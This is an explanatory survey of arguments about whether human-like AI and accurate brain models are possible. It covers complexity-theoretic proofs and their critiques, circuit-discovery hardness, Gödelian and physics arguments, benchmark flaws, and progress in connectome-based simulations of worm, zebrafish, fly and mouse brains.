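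The proof is a reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be hard in 2022. The solver is given strings of n bits, each with a one-bit label. Either an efficient program of limited length predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to say which. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a quick method for AI-by-Learning. The solver could feed it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours". If a perfect program exists, the method should find one that beats guessing. Otherwise there is none to find, and testing the method's output on fresh examples would show which case holds. A quick method for AI-by-Learning would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.

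Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of it. They call such systems "at best decoys".

### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof establishes much less than this, because D stands for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem, D is the distribution of what people do in various situations, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can quickly sample from. The reduction needs the second meaning, because the strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance need not resemble anything people do. A learning method could therefore work well on human behaviour but fail on Perfect-vs-Chance.

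Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People playing chess, for instance, follow its rules. So the theorem shows only that no method can quickly learn every pattern that a short, efficient program could produce. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some patterns are easy to generate and infeasible to learn. Cryptographers rely on this when they design functions that scramble a message so that nobody can unscramble it.

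Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks that machines can learn. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so he could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show, and conclude that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs. Neural networks learned to do this in 2012. In case anyone suspects that ImageNet is an intractable problem that engineers somehow solved anyway, he adds a task that is certainly easy, telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same reasoning would make this task intractable too.

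No learning method is necessarily better than another on an arbitrary problem, but an engineer only needs one that works on the data they have. The networks that mastered ImageNet, for example, had a structure that suited pictures. The theorem also doesn't set a lower limit on how hard the real task is, because although van Rooij and colleagues made Dr Ingenia's job easier by supplying perfect data, they made it harder by requiring a method that works for every distribution.

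Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm and that their behaviour therefore includes the unlearnable patterns. He argues that people have little working memory and use pen and paper for long calculations, and that learning becomes easier if the data include what they write down. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, nobody could predict the coded message, but he does not regard that as an interesting failure. The complicated algorithms that people follow mostly exist as published code, from which a machine could learn them.

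He does not claim that learning to behave like a person is tractable. Nobody has shown that it is, either, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that human-level AI is inevitable. Someone might still prove that the real, structured problem is hard, but they would first need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like" behaviour.

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still admits data no person would produce, such as strings of gibberish. In later work, van Rooij has put more weight on a different argument. *Modern Alchemy*, by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, criticises "makeism", their term for a family of views that includes the belief that building a mind explains it. That criticism does not depend on the theorem, since an engineer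 could build a machine without understanding it.

The progress of AI also makes the theorem hard to apply to the near future. Language models already meet its low standard for written text, because they continue a passage as a person might far more often than random guessing would. Van Rooij and colleagues expected readers to point to the success of current systems, and replied that these systems' performance cannot scale up. But performance has continued to scale up on the tasks that METR measures. This doesn't contradict a theorem about situations of unlimited complexity, but it counts against the forecast for the next few decades.

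### Explaining behaviour from perfect data

Rich, van Rooij and colleagues studied the task of explaining a brain, which is different from building a machine. They imagine a scientist, Dr Conjectura, who has an error-free record of what some system did in many situations. Dr Conjectura wants a description of a function (a rule for what the system does in each situation) or of an algorithm (the steps by which it does it). The description must agree with every entry in the record and be short enough to fit in an article or a book.

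They proved that this inference is intractable for some of the languages in which a scientist might write explanations, even if every candidate explanation is quick to compute. Without a limit on length, it can be uncomputable, meaning that no method solves every case even with unlimited time. An explanation that fits only half of the data is just as hard to find, and the problem remains hard when the system has few internal states and follows simple rules. However, checking an explanation against the record is quick, so a scientist who came across a good one could recognise it.

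Rich and colleagues conclude that no fixed procedure can replace scientific judgement, and advise cognitive scientists to tolerate many different approaches. They think explanations will not necessarily follow, even if better experiments remove the uncertainty in the data.

The theorem generalises Turing's challenge to work out his Manchester program from its replies. It has the same weakness as the Ingenia theorem, because nothing in it is specific to minds. The "situations" could be dates and the "behaviours" the positions of planets. Finding a short law that fits such a record is just as intractable in general, yet astronomers found one. They did not search all possible laws, and the planets turned out to follow a simple one. If the brain's behaviour also has a simple explanation, scientists may find it in a similar way.

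### Finding the neurons that matter

Dr Conjectura sees only behaviour, but neuroscientists can also look inside the brain. Ramaswamy imagined an experimenter with nearly every ability a neuroscientist could want. The experimenter studies an animal that performs one task, knows the animal's connectome, can record every neuron, and can stimulate or silence any set of neurons. After each experiment, the experimenter learns whether the animal still performed the task.

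Ramaswamy asked how hard it is to find two kinds of sets. A "degenerate circuit" is a set of neurons that is enough for the behaviour when the experimenter silences all the others. A "vital set" contains at least one neuron from every degenerate circuit, so silencing it always abolishes the behaviour. He posed six questions, such as which degenerate circuit is the smallest, which single neurons are vital, and how many vital sets of a given size have no unnecessary members. Unless P = NP, no quick method answers any of the six for every possible circuit. (He writes that they need exponentially many experiments, which is somewhat more than P ≠ NP implies.)

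His first proof starts from a problem about acquaintances. Given a list of who knows whom, are there k people who all know one another? This problem is NP-hard, and Ramaswamy turned any such list into a small nervous system:

1. A sensory neuron starts the behaviour and a motor neuron carries it out. Between them is one neuron for each person, and two of these connect to each other if the people know each other.
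2. A signal from the sensory neuron makes every middle neuron fire once. A middle neuron fires again only if at least k − 1 of the neurons connected to it have just fired.
3. If the experimenter silences all but k of the middle neurons, the motor neuron fires only if all k fire twice. For that, each must have connections with all the others.

So some circuit of k + 2 neurons is enough for the behaviour exactly when some k people all know one another. A quick way to find such circuits would therefore also solve the acquaintance problem. The result holds even if the experimenter has a perfect simulation of the nervous system. Ramaswamy showed that counting vital sets is also hard in circuits made of separate modules, which some scientists had hoped would be easier to understand.

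The limit is tighter for experiments on a living animal, which must finish within its lifetime. Most of the species he considered have more neurons than seconds in their lives. At one experiment per second, testing each of a person's 86 billion neurons once would take about 34 lifetimes of 80 years. A simulation would remove this limit.

Relaxing the question makes the problem much easier. If an experimenter silences all the neurons one after another in a fixed order, the behaviour is present at the start and absent at the end, so at some point silencing one more neuron must abolish it. The experimenter can find such a point by testing halfway along the order, then halfway through the part in which the behaviour disappears, and so on. For 100 billion neurons this takes about 37 experiments. The neurons still active just before that point are enough for the behaviour, and the next one silenced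 is essential to that set. The set may also contain billions of neurons that contribute nothing.

Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, proved a stronger result for four of the six questions, showing that they are PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, and theorists think its hardest problems are harder than those in NP. Even finding a circuit whose size is within a certain factor of the smallest is PSPACE-hard, and this holds even if the factor grows slowly with the number of neurons.

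The reason is that predicting their model circuits is already hard. The neurons are simple switches with at most six connections each, and the task is to predict whether the output neuron will ever fire after a single input. Because the connections can form loops, n neurons can pass through as many as 2^n states before the output neuron fires. This difficulty matters less for animals, which have to respond in time. A computer can check whether the neuron fires within 1,000 steps by simulating them. This objection doesn't apply to Ramaswamy's results, because in his first proof the motor neuron responds after only two rounds of firing.

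### Circuits in artificial networks

Researchers who study artificial networks actually have the complete access that Ramaswamy imagined. Many of them hope to explain a network by finding a small circuit within it that produces a particular behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a simple layered network contains a circuit of at most a given size that matches the whole network's output. This holds both for a single input and for all possible inputs.

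They also ruled out several kinds of quick approximation. No quick method can guarantee a circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of neurons, or get as close to the smallest as the researcher likes in exchange for more computing time. Given widely believed conjectures, no quick method can be right in all but a few cases, or right with high probability. A quick method that always finds a circuit at most, say, ten times larger than necessary could still exist.

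In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), they extended the analysis to other questions that researchers ask about networks:

| What the researcher wants to find | Difficulty for a single input |
|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that is enough for the behaviour | NP-hard |
| A limited number of neurons whose removal changes the behaviour | NP-hard |
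| A limited number of neurons that every sufficient circuit shares | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit and one neuron that it cannot do without | Quick |

The three hard cases remain hard even when the network is shallow, and the approximations studied are intractable too. A researcher who supplies two sets of inputs can quickly find neurons that respond strongly to one set and weakly to the other.

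For the first two questions in the table, Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the task into a satisfiability problem, because programs for solving such problems work reasonably well in practice even though the problems are NP-hard. This is not possible for the first question if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because that version is harder still. They think this difficulty partly explains why circuits that seem to account for a behaviour sometimes fail on new inputs. A common automated method removes parts of a network one at a time as long as the behaviour barely changes. They argue that because this method is quick, it probably finds circuits of the kind in the last row of the table rather than the smallest ones.

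### A theorem about every case and a single brain

Computational hardness is a property of a whole problem, and a single brain is only one case. Any single case can be solved quickly by a program that just prints the right answer. The hardness theorems are informative about the brain only if it resembles the hard cases, and nobody has shown that it does.

Ramaswamy offers a reason to think the problem is intractable. The circuits in his proofs look rather simple, so he expects circuits that do more complicated things to be at least as hard to understand. But difficulty doesn't always increase with complexity. Working out whether a million two-statement conditions can all be met is easier than doing the same for some much shorter lists of three-statement conditions. Adolfi and colleagues concede that trained networks may have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think experiments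 so far suggest otherwise, since different methods often disagree about the same network. Nobody has comparable evidence about real brains.

Biologists have found some sets of neurons of the kind these theorems concern. Sharma and Srivastava cite an experiment in which silencing a single pair of neurons in a fruit fly eliminated certain feeding behaviours. Ramaswamy cites one in which animals performed a learned movement without their motor cortex, a region scientists had thought crucial. Neither discovery required a search through all possible sets of neurons, because the biologists had ideas about where to look.

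The theorems count against the expectation that understanding will follow once there are enough data. In each proof the investigator has all the data the problem allows, and still no procedure is guaranteed to work quickly. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor gave a practical example of the same difficulty. Even complete data on the worm *C. elegans* would not guarantee an explanation. Its 302 neurons form about 10^91 possible subsets, too many to test them all. Ramaswamy recommends looking for questions that are easy to answer in the kinds of circuit that animals have, although he expects this to take much new theory.

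## Whether physics and mathematics allow a model of the brain

Researchers who prove hardness theorems assume that a good explanation of the brain exists and ask how long it would take to find. Some pessimists go further and argue that nobody could ever have an accurate model, however long they looked. Optimists answer with a short argument from physics:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. A universal computer, meaning one that can run any program if it has enough time and memory, can simulate any physical system as accurately as anyone likes.
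3. So a universal computer can simulate the brain.

### The conjecture in the second step

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts the first step. The second is a conjecture, although people often confuse it with a much safer claim, the Church-Turing thesis. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed that a simple abstract device, now called a Turing machine, can carry out every calculation that a person could do by following a fixed procedure. Later writers extended the thesis to physics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains. But the original thesis is about what people can calculate by following rules, and it implies nothing about what neurons do. Some people infer from it that a machine can simulate a mind, which the philosopher Jack Copeland calls the "Church-Turing fallacy". *Computationalism Church Turing Thesis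 Church Turing Fallacy* finds what may be the earliest example in von Neumann's writing.

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a single universal machine, suitably programmed, can perfectly simulate any physical object on which people could experiment. This is now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. A simulation is perfect in his sense if no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original. If the original behaves randomly, the simulation only has to produce each possible result with the same probability.

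A Turing machine cannot strictly meet this standard in classical physics, where quantities vary continuously, so it has to approximate them. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as physicists know, it could simulate every real finite system. Quantum computers can do some tasks faster, but a Turing machine can compute everything they can. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, although the time needed grows exponentially. So even if the brain relied on the known quantum effects, an ordinary computer could in principle reproduce its behaviour, though perhaps far too slowly to be useful.

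Deutsch regarded the principle as an empirical claim, like the conservation of energy. Nobody can test it directly, because no experiment could rule out all of the infinitely many programs that might simulate a given object. Physicists can only check whether their well-tested theories are compatible with it. *Quantum gravity computers* cites as evidence engineers' successful simulations of cars in wind tunnels and of bridges not yet built. This evidence is rather one-sided, since engineers mostly simulate things whose equations they already know.

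In a 2012 essay (abridged in Oxford Martin School, 2012), Deutsch concluded that machines with general intelligence must be possible, because a general-purpose computer can reproduce whatever the laws of physics require objects to do. He also wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, because nobody knew what to program. The principle implies that some program would work but does not show how to find it.

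### Gödel's theorem and Penrose's physics

Lucas and Penrose both use Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that the conclusion of the argument from physics is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out Lucas's version, which dates from 1961. A machine that prints truths of arithmetic by fixed rules corresponds to a formal system, S. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "This sentence cannot be proved in S". If S is consistent, the machine will never print the sentence, which is therefore true. Lucas argued that a person can see that it is true, so the person is not that machine. Adding the sentence to the machine's rules only produces a new machine, with a new sentence that it cannot prove. Lucas claimed only that a person surpasses any given machine in this one respect, so machines' success at proving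 theorems does not refute him.

The usual reply is that a person can see only that if S is consistent, the sentence is true, and the machine can prove this too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person would have to know that S is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Someone whose mind worked exactly like S would therefore have no advantage over the machine. Lucas answered that people drop a contradiction when they notice one, whereas an inconsistent machine would prove any statement. This makes it plausible that people are roughly consistent, but his argument requires them to know that S, the system they are supposed to be, is consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added that the mind's rules might be too complicated for anybody to construct the sentence, though Lucas thought that colleagues and computers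 could help.

In 1994 Penrose offered a new version of the argument. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning it proves only truths, so F is sound. F remains sound if I add the statement that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system is true, although that system cannot prove it. But the enlarged system is supposed to include everything I can work out. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

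The philosopher David Chalmers thought the argument's weakest point was the claim to know one's own soundness. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, whose error nobody exposed until 1890. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that only what they regard as "unassailably" true counts. McDermott found this too vague. *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) endorses a detailed refutation of both Lucas and Penrose by Stanisław Krajewski. Gödel was more cautious than Lucas and Penrose. He concluded that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems in arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable, and Koellner stresses that he did not argue that his theorems rule out a mechanical mind.

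Penrose also reasoned that if no computer can do what a mathematician does, the brain must use physical processes that no computer can reproduce. He looked for them in quantum effects inside microtubules, the tiny protein tubes that help give cells their shape. Quantum computers can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't, given enough time, so known quantum physics would not be enough, and he expects a revolution in physics. If he is right, the second step of the argument from physics is false.

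Logic does not forbid such a discovery. Deutsch imagined a device that could tell whether any given program will eventually stop, which no Turing machine can do. An ordinary computer could refute the theory behind the device by finishing a program that the device had classified as never stopping. But nobody has found such a process in the brain. S. A. Klein objected that quantum effects would be hard to find there because the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy. He added that Penrose accepts that neurons fire classically, which leaves quantum effects little opportunity to act across the brain. Chalmers did not see why quantum processes should give rise to experience any more than computation does. These objections do not disprove the proposal, but anyone who rejects the argument from Gödel's theorem has little reason to believe it.

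### Landgrebe and Smith's case

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith oppose the argument from physics without appealing to new physics. Their *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the thesis of their 2022 book that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They are strict materialists. They argue that no one can ever obtain the brain's equations, their parameter values or the starting state, but they do not claim that its behaviour would be uncomputable if people knew the equations. By their reckoning, a simulation from basic physics would need the initial quantum state of about 10^26 interacting particles and a description of the surroundings, with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

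Landgrebe and Smith's argument covers what they call complex systems, as opposed to "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. A complex system constantly takes in energy, its parts and boundaries change, and its behaviour depends on its context. It is also non-ergodic, which they treat as the formal core of their case.

A process is ergodic if the average along one path over a long time equals the average across many copies of the process at one moment. They illustrate the failure of this with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The mean of these is 1.05, so on average a huge crowd of players gains 5% a round. But a single player who keeps playing gets about as many losses as wins, and one of each multiplies wealth by

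1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

That is a loss of 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the mathematical average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but a typical player has 52 cents. The average is so much higher because of a few extremely lucky players.

The gamble is nevertheless easy to model. Peters and Gell-Mann, in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), do this by following the logarithm of wealth. Each round either adds 0.405 to the logarithm or subtracts 0.511, so it falls by 0.053 per round on average, both across the crowd and for one player over time. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) notes that anyone who plays for long enough will almost certainly lose at about that rate.

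Landgrebe and Smith say that this gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think have no such regularity. But then it cannot support their conclusion either. The gamble is non-ergodic by their own definition, yet one sentence describes its rules completely. If brains are impossible to model, the reason has to be something other than non-ergodicity, such as rules that keep changing.

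They do suggest a reason of this kind when they discuss machine learning. A network learns from a sample of data, and statistical theory guarantees similar performance on new data only if both come from the same distribution. They argue that people and their surroundings change constantly, so new data will always differ from the old. This is a difficulty, but a network may still work without the guarantee. How well it works depends on how far the new situations differ from the old ones in ways that matter, and researchers can measure that.

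Some optimists appeal instead to a theorem about neural networks. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a large enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as required. Landgrebe and Smith are right that this does not settle the matter, because the theorem does not guarantee that training on limited data will find the right network, and it covers only functions that stay fixed.

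### Whether a model has to follow one brain

Landgrebe and Smith's final objection to the argument from physics is that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system. In a review of their book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) distinguishes between copying a particular system and making another of the same kind. Meteorologists may never predict to the minute when a certain hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, a machine with human-level intelligence would not have to match what any actual person's brain will do next.

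Chaos, the rapid growth of tiny differences in the starting state, makes it hard to copy a particular system. If an error doubled ten times a second, a measurement accurate to one part in a billion would be useless after about three seconds. Simon notes that researchers still debate how chaotic a healthy brain is. Even if it is very chaotic, that limits forecasts of a single path but does not prevent a model from producing the right range of paths.

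Noise makes it harder to justify requiring a model to follow a brain's exact path. If random events inside cells affect what a brain does, the same brain put back into the same state would sometimes act differently, and it would be odd to require a closer match from a model. Deutsch's definition of a perfect simulation already allows for this, since the simulation only has to get the probabilities right.

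The starting state matters much more for an emulation of a particular person, so the difficulty of measuring a living brain counts most strongly against plans to copy individuals. Simon agrees that differences between an emulation and the original would raise doubts about whether the person had survived. But he thinks the question is far from settled, because people also change without ceasing to be themselves.

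The figure of 10^26 particles is no guide to how much detail a model needs. A glass of water has roughly 10^25 molecules, and engineers predict how it will flow without tracking any of them. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) quotes a correspondent who uses this example to argue that a designer should first ask how much accuracy the job requires. A pessimist can answer that water molecules are interchangeable and neurons are not. That is a good reason to think a brain model needs far more detail than a water model, but it does not show that the model must track individual particles.

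Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system, because even a partial disturbance, such as drug intoxication, impairs that behaviour. But this shows only that the disturbed part matters. A model may still be able to leave out much of that part's detail, just as a flight simulator does not need to model every rivet in a plane's wings.

They say that people respond well to situations they have not prepared for, and call this ability intelligence. Simon doubts that people cope as well as this suggests. Nobody copes perfectly with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and imperfect computer models are among the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes. Either imperfect models are enough for people to cope, in which case a machine does not need perfect ones, or they are not enough and people do not cope either.

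He also doubts that computers are limited to simple behaviour. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few fixed rules, as in Rule 110, can form very complex patterns. Training a neural network has several of the features Landgrebe and Smith list, since the network's parameters keep changing and training can get stuck in one region of possibilities. So even if intelligence requires complexity in their sense, people might be able to produce it without first having equations for a brain.

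Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's own university, objects to the word "impossible". Landgrebe and Smith's example of mathematical impossibility is Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, but in Rapaport's view they offer no comparable proof. They show at most that no known mathematics models complex systems completely. To argue that nobody will invent mathematics that does, their book relies on the doubts of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. The 2026 paper ends similarly, with the statement that its authors "do not think" the human mind can create such mathematics.

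Their conclusion is also too broad. They write that all organisms and "all of inanimate nature" behave in ways that mathematical models cannot capture. Taken literally, this would rule out predicting eclipses. They accept partial models for limited purposes, so they need to show that no partial model could be good enough for intelligence. A general argument about complex systems cannot establish that.

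Critics of the argument from physics are nevertheless right about its limits. The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle does not supply the equations for a brain, or any reason to expect that someone will find them. Whether scientists can learn enough to model a brain is an empirical question, and the record of existing brain models is better evidence on it than either side's general argument.

### Test scores and an unsolved problem

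Some optimists point out that AI systems already show general abilities. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the standard tests used to support such claims are badly flawed. One of their main examples is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff audited 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions, presumably because the solutions had been in their training data. On a newer test that used private code to prevent this, leading models scored about 23%, compared with more than 70% on the old one, though the new problems were also harder.

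The audit only partly supports their case. Solutions leaked into the training data make a model look better than it is, but a test that rejects correct answers makes it look worse. The audit also covered only problems the model had failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole test.

Landgrebe and Smith describe similar problems with other tests. When researchers hid wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some models could guess them, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' preferences, and some companies privately tested many versions of their models there and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a score stops being a good measure of ability once it becomes a target.

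They accept that models still make measurable, though smaller, progress on tests designed to prevent leaks, and they do not claim that bad tests prove machines incapable. But they predict that constantly renewed tests will expose the machines' limits because, in their view, a machine cannot handle sequences of text that were absent from its training material.

Six weeks after the date on their paper, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI system, Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, checked it with several independent programs and certified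 it as correct the next day, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. The result contradicts the prediction, at least for mathematics, and leaked answers cannot explain it because nobody had a proof to leak.

The proof is much weaker evidence about open-ended behaviour. Alpöge described a research collaboration, and menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that this does not show the public version of Claude would solve such a problem unaided. Mathematics also lacks the feature that Landgrebe and Smith think defeats machines, because the rules of proof do not change while someone is working. A program searching for a proof can fail thousands of times without harm and use a checker to identify valid attempts. Someone trying to calm a frightened child has no checker, and each failed attempt changes the situation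 for the next one.

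## How far models of real brains have got

To model a brain neuron by neuron, researchers need a connectome (a map of all its neurons and the connections between them), recordings of the neurons' activity, and a simulation that combines the two. Getting the map and the recordings from the same animal is hard. Researchers record from a living brain, often by making its neurons produce a protein that glows when the cell is active. To map the connections, they have to kill the animal, cut its brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the cells from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

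Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on this. Their figures for the five animals they reviewed, as of September 2025, are:

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped down to single synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, in several animals | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, tracing unfinished | 70,000 to 80,000, about once a second |
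| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain, with about 50 million synapses | Part of the brain at single-cell resolution |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Up to 1 million, twice a second |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | About 100 with one probe |

Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, fast enough to catch every spike. Mapping the connections between neurons has advanced faster. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, whereas recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. At the zebrafish price, a human connectome would still cost $8.6 trillion, and the real figure would probably be higher because human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

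### The worm and the zebrafish

A volunteer project called OpenWorm has been trying to simulate the worm since 2011. Its model can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass only from the nervous system to the body, so the simulated worm gets no feedback from its own movements. A newer model, BAAIWorm (2024), includes this feedback. It simulates 136 neurons in fine detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles, and the simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical. Its builders could check their simulated cells against electrical recordings from only five neurons. They also adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled real recordings, so part of the resemblance is a result of the fitting.

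The worm's wiring diagram also omits much of its signalling. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch. The worm has genes for more than 300 neuropeptides, one class of these chemicals, and none of the simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides. The wiring is also less fixed than biologists once assumed, since 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

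Another approach is to ignore the biology and train a neural network on recordings. Simeon and colleagues (2024) did this with data from 284 worms, and their networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. They estimated from how quickly the errors fell with more data that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can watch most of the brain through a microscope. The ZAPBench dataset contains two hours of activity from over 70,000 neurons in one fish as it saw moving patterns, flashes and other displays. The team that made it is also mapping the fish's connections, which will give researchers both the activity and the wiring of one vertebrate brain. The recording takes about one picture a second, roughly a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons. Artificial neural networks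 trained on it predict the next moment better than they predict half a minute ahead, and a first attempt to improve them with data from two other fish failed.

In a smaller zebrafish study, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in the part of the brainstem that holds the eyes steady. From this map they built a very simple model in which each connection's strength depended on its share of the synapses the receiving cell gets. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish.

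### Two models of the fly

The fruit fly has the largest brain that anyone has fully mapped. Proofreading took about 33 person-years, or 19 minutes per neuron, compared with more than 11 hours per neuron in an earlier, mostly manual effort. Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned this map into a model of over 127,400 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the resulting charge, and fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. The effect of one neuron on another is

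strength = number of synapses × (+1 or −1) × W

The sign depends on whether the first neuron excites or inhibits others, which the researchers inferred from predictions of the chemical it releases. W is the same for every synapse and is the only number they fitted. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts reached about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

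They then activated or silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model was right in 91% of 164 cases, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu. It also predicted that a little-studied type of taste neuron suppresses feeding. Tuning a single adjustable number could not have produced 164 separate results, so most of the model's success must come from the wiring and the signs.

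But most of the tests concerned feeding and grooming, whose circuits neuroscientists already knew well. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, unlike those of a living fly. It also omits electrical synapses, and it treats dopamine, which changes how other neurons respond, as a simple excitatory signal. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain with the spontaneous activity of a real one.

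Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled the fly's visual system, which consists of hundreds of similar columns. They mapped the connections in a small region and repeated the pattern to make a network of about 45,000 neurons in 721 columns. They could not tell from the wiring how quickly each cell type responds or how strong its synapses are. To find these values, they showed the network clips from an animated film and adjusted them until a second network, which read the activity of some of the neurons, could estimate the speed and direction of movement at every point in the picture.

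They never trained the model on recordings of neurons, but its cells came to behave like real ones. Some responded to brightening light and others to dimming light, and the T4 and T5 cells responded to movement in particular directions, as they do in the fly. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on brain emulation, notes that the predictions matched recordings from dozens of experiments. The results depended heavily on the correct wiring and signs, so training alone does not explain them.

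This method works only if researchers can guess what a circuit is for. Detecting movement was a good guess for part of the fly's eye, but nobody could write down a similar goal for most of the human cortex.

### Mouse and human brains

The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before mapping the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of these neurons while the mouse watched films. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected only about 1,700 of the axons. Correcting a difficult mouse neuron takes around 40 hours, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that proofreading a whole mouse brain could cost more than a billion dollars. Software may greatly reduce the time and cost. One system, PATHFINDER, increased the speed of proofreading 84-fold on high-quality images.

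In November 2025 researchers from Japan's University of Electro-Communications and the Allen Institute announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Fugaku can perform more than 4×10^17 operations per second. The simulation has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). It divides each neuron into many compartments to follow the voltage along the cell's branches. The team showed the simulated cortex at rest and hopes to use the model to study how seizures spread and how diseases such as Alzheimer's damage brain networks.

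This is a great achievement in computing, but it is weaker evidence that the model behaves like a mouse. Nobody has mapped the synapses of an entire mouse cortex, so the team relied on databases of cell types and of the pathways between regions. The model's connections are therefore plausible, but they are not those of any actual mouse. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called it "a technical milestone". His colleague Tadashi Yamazaki said it was only the first step.

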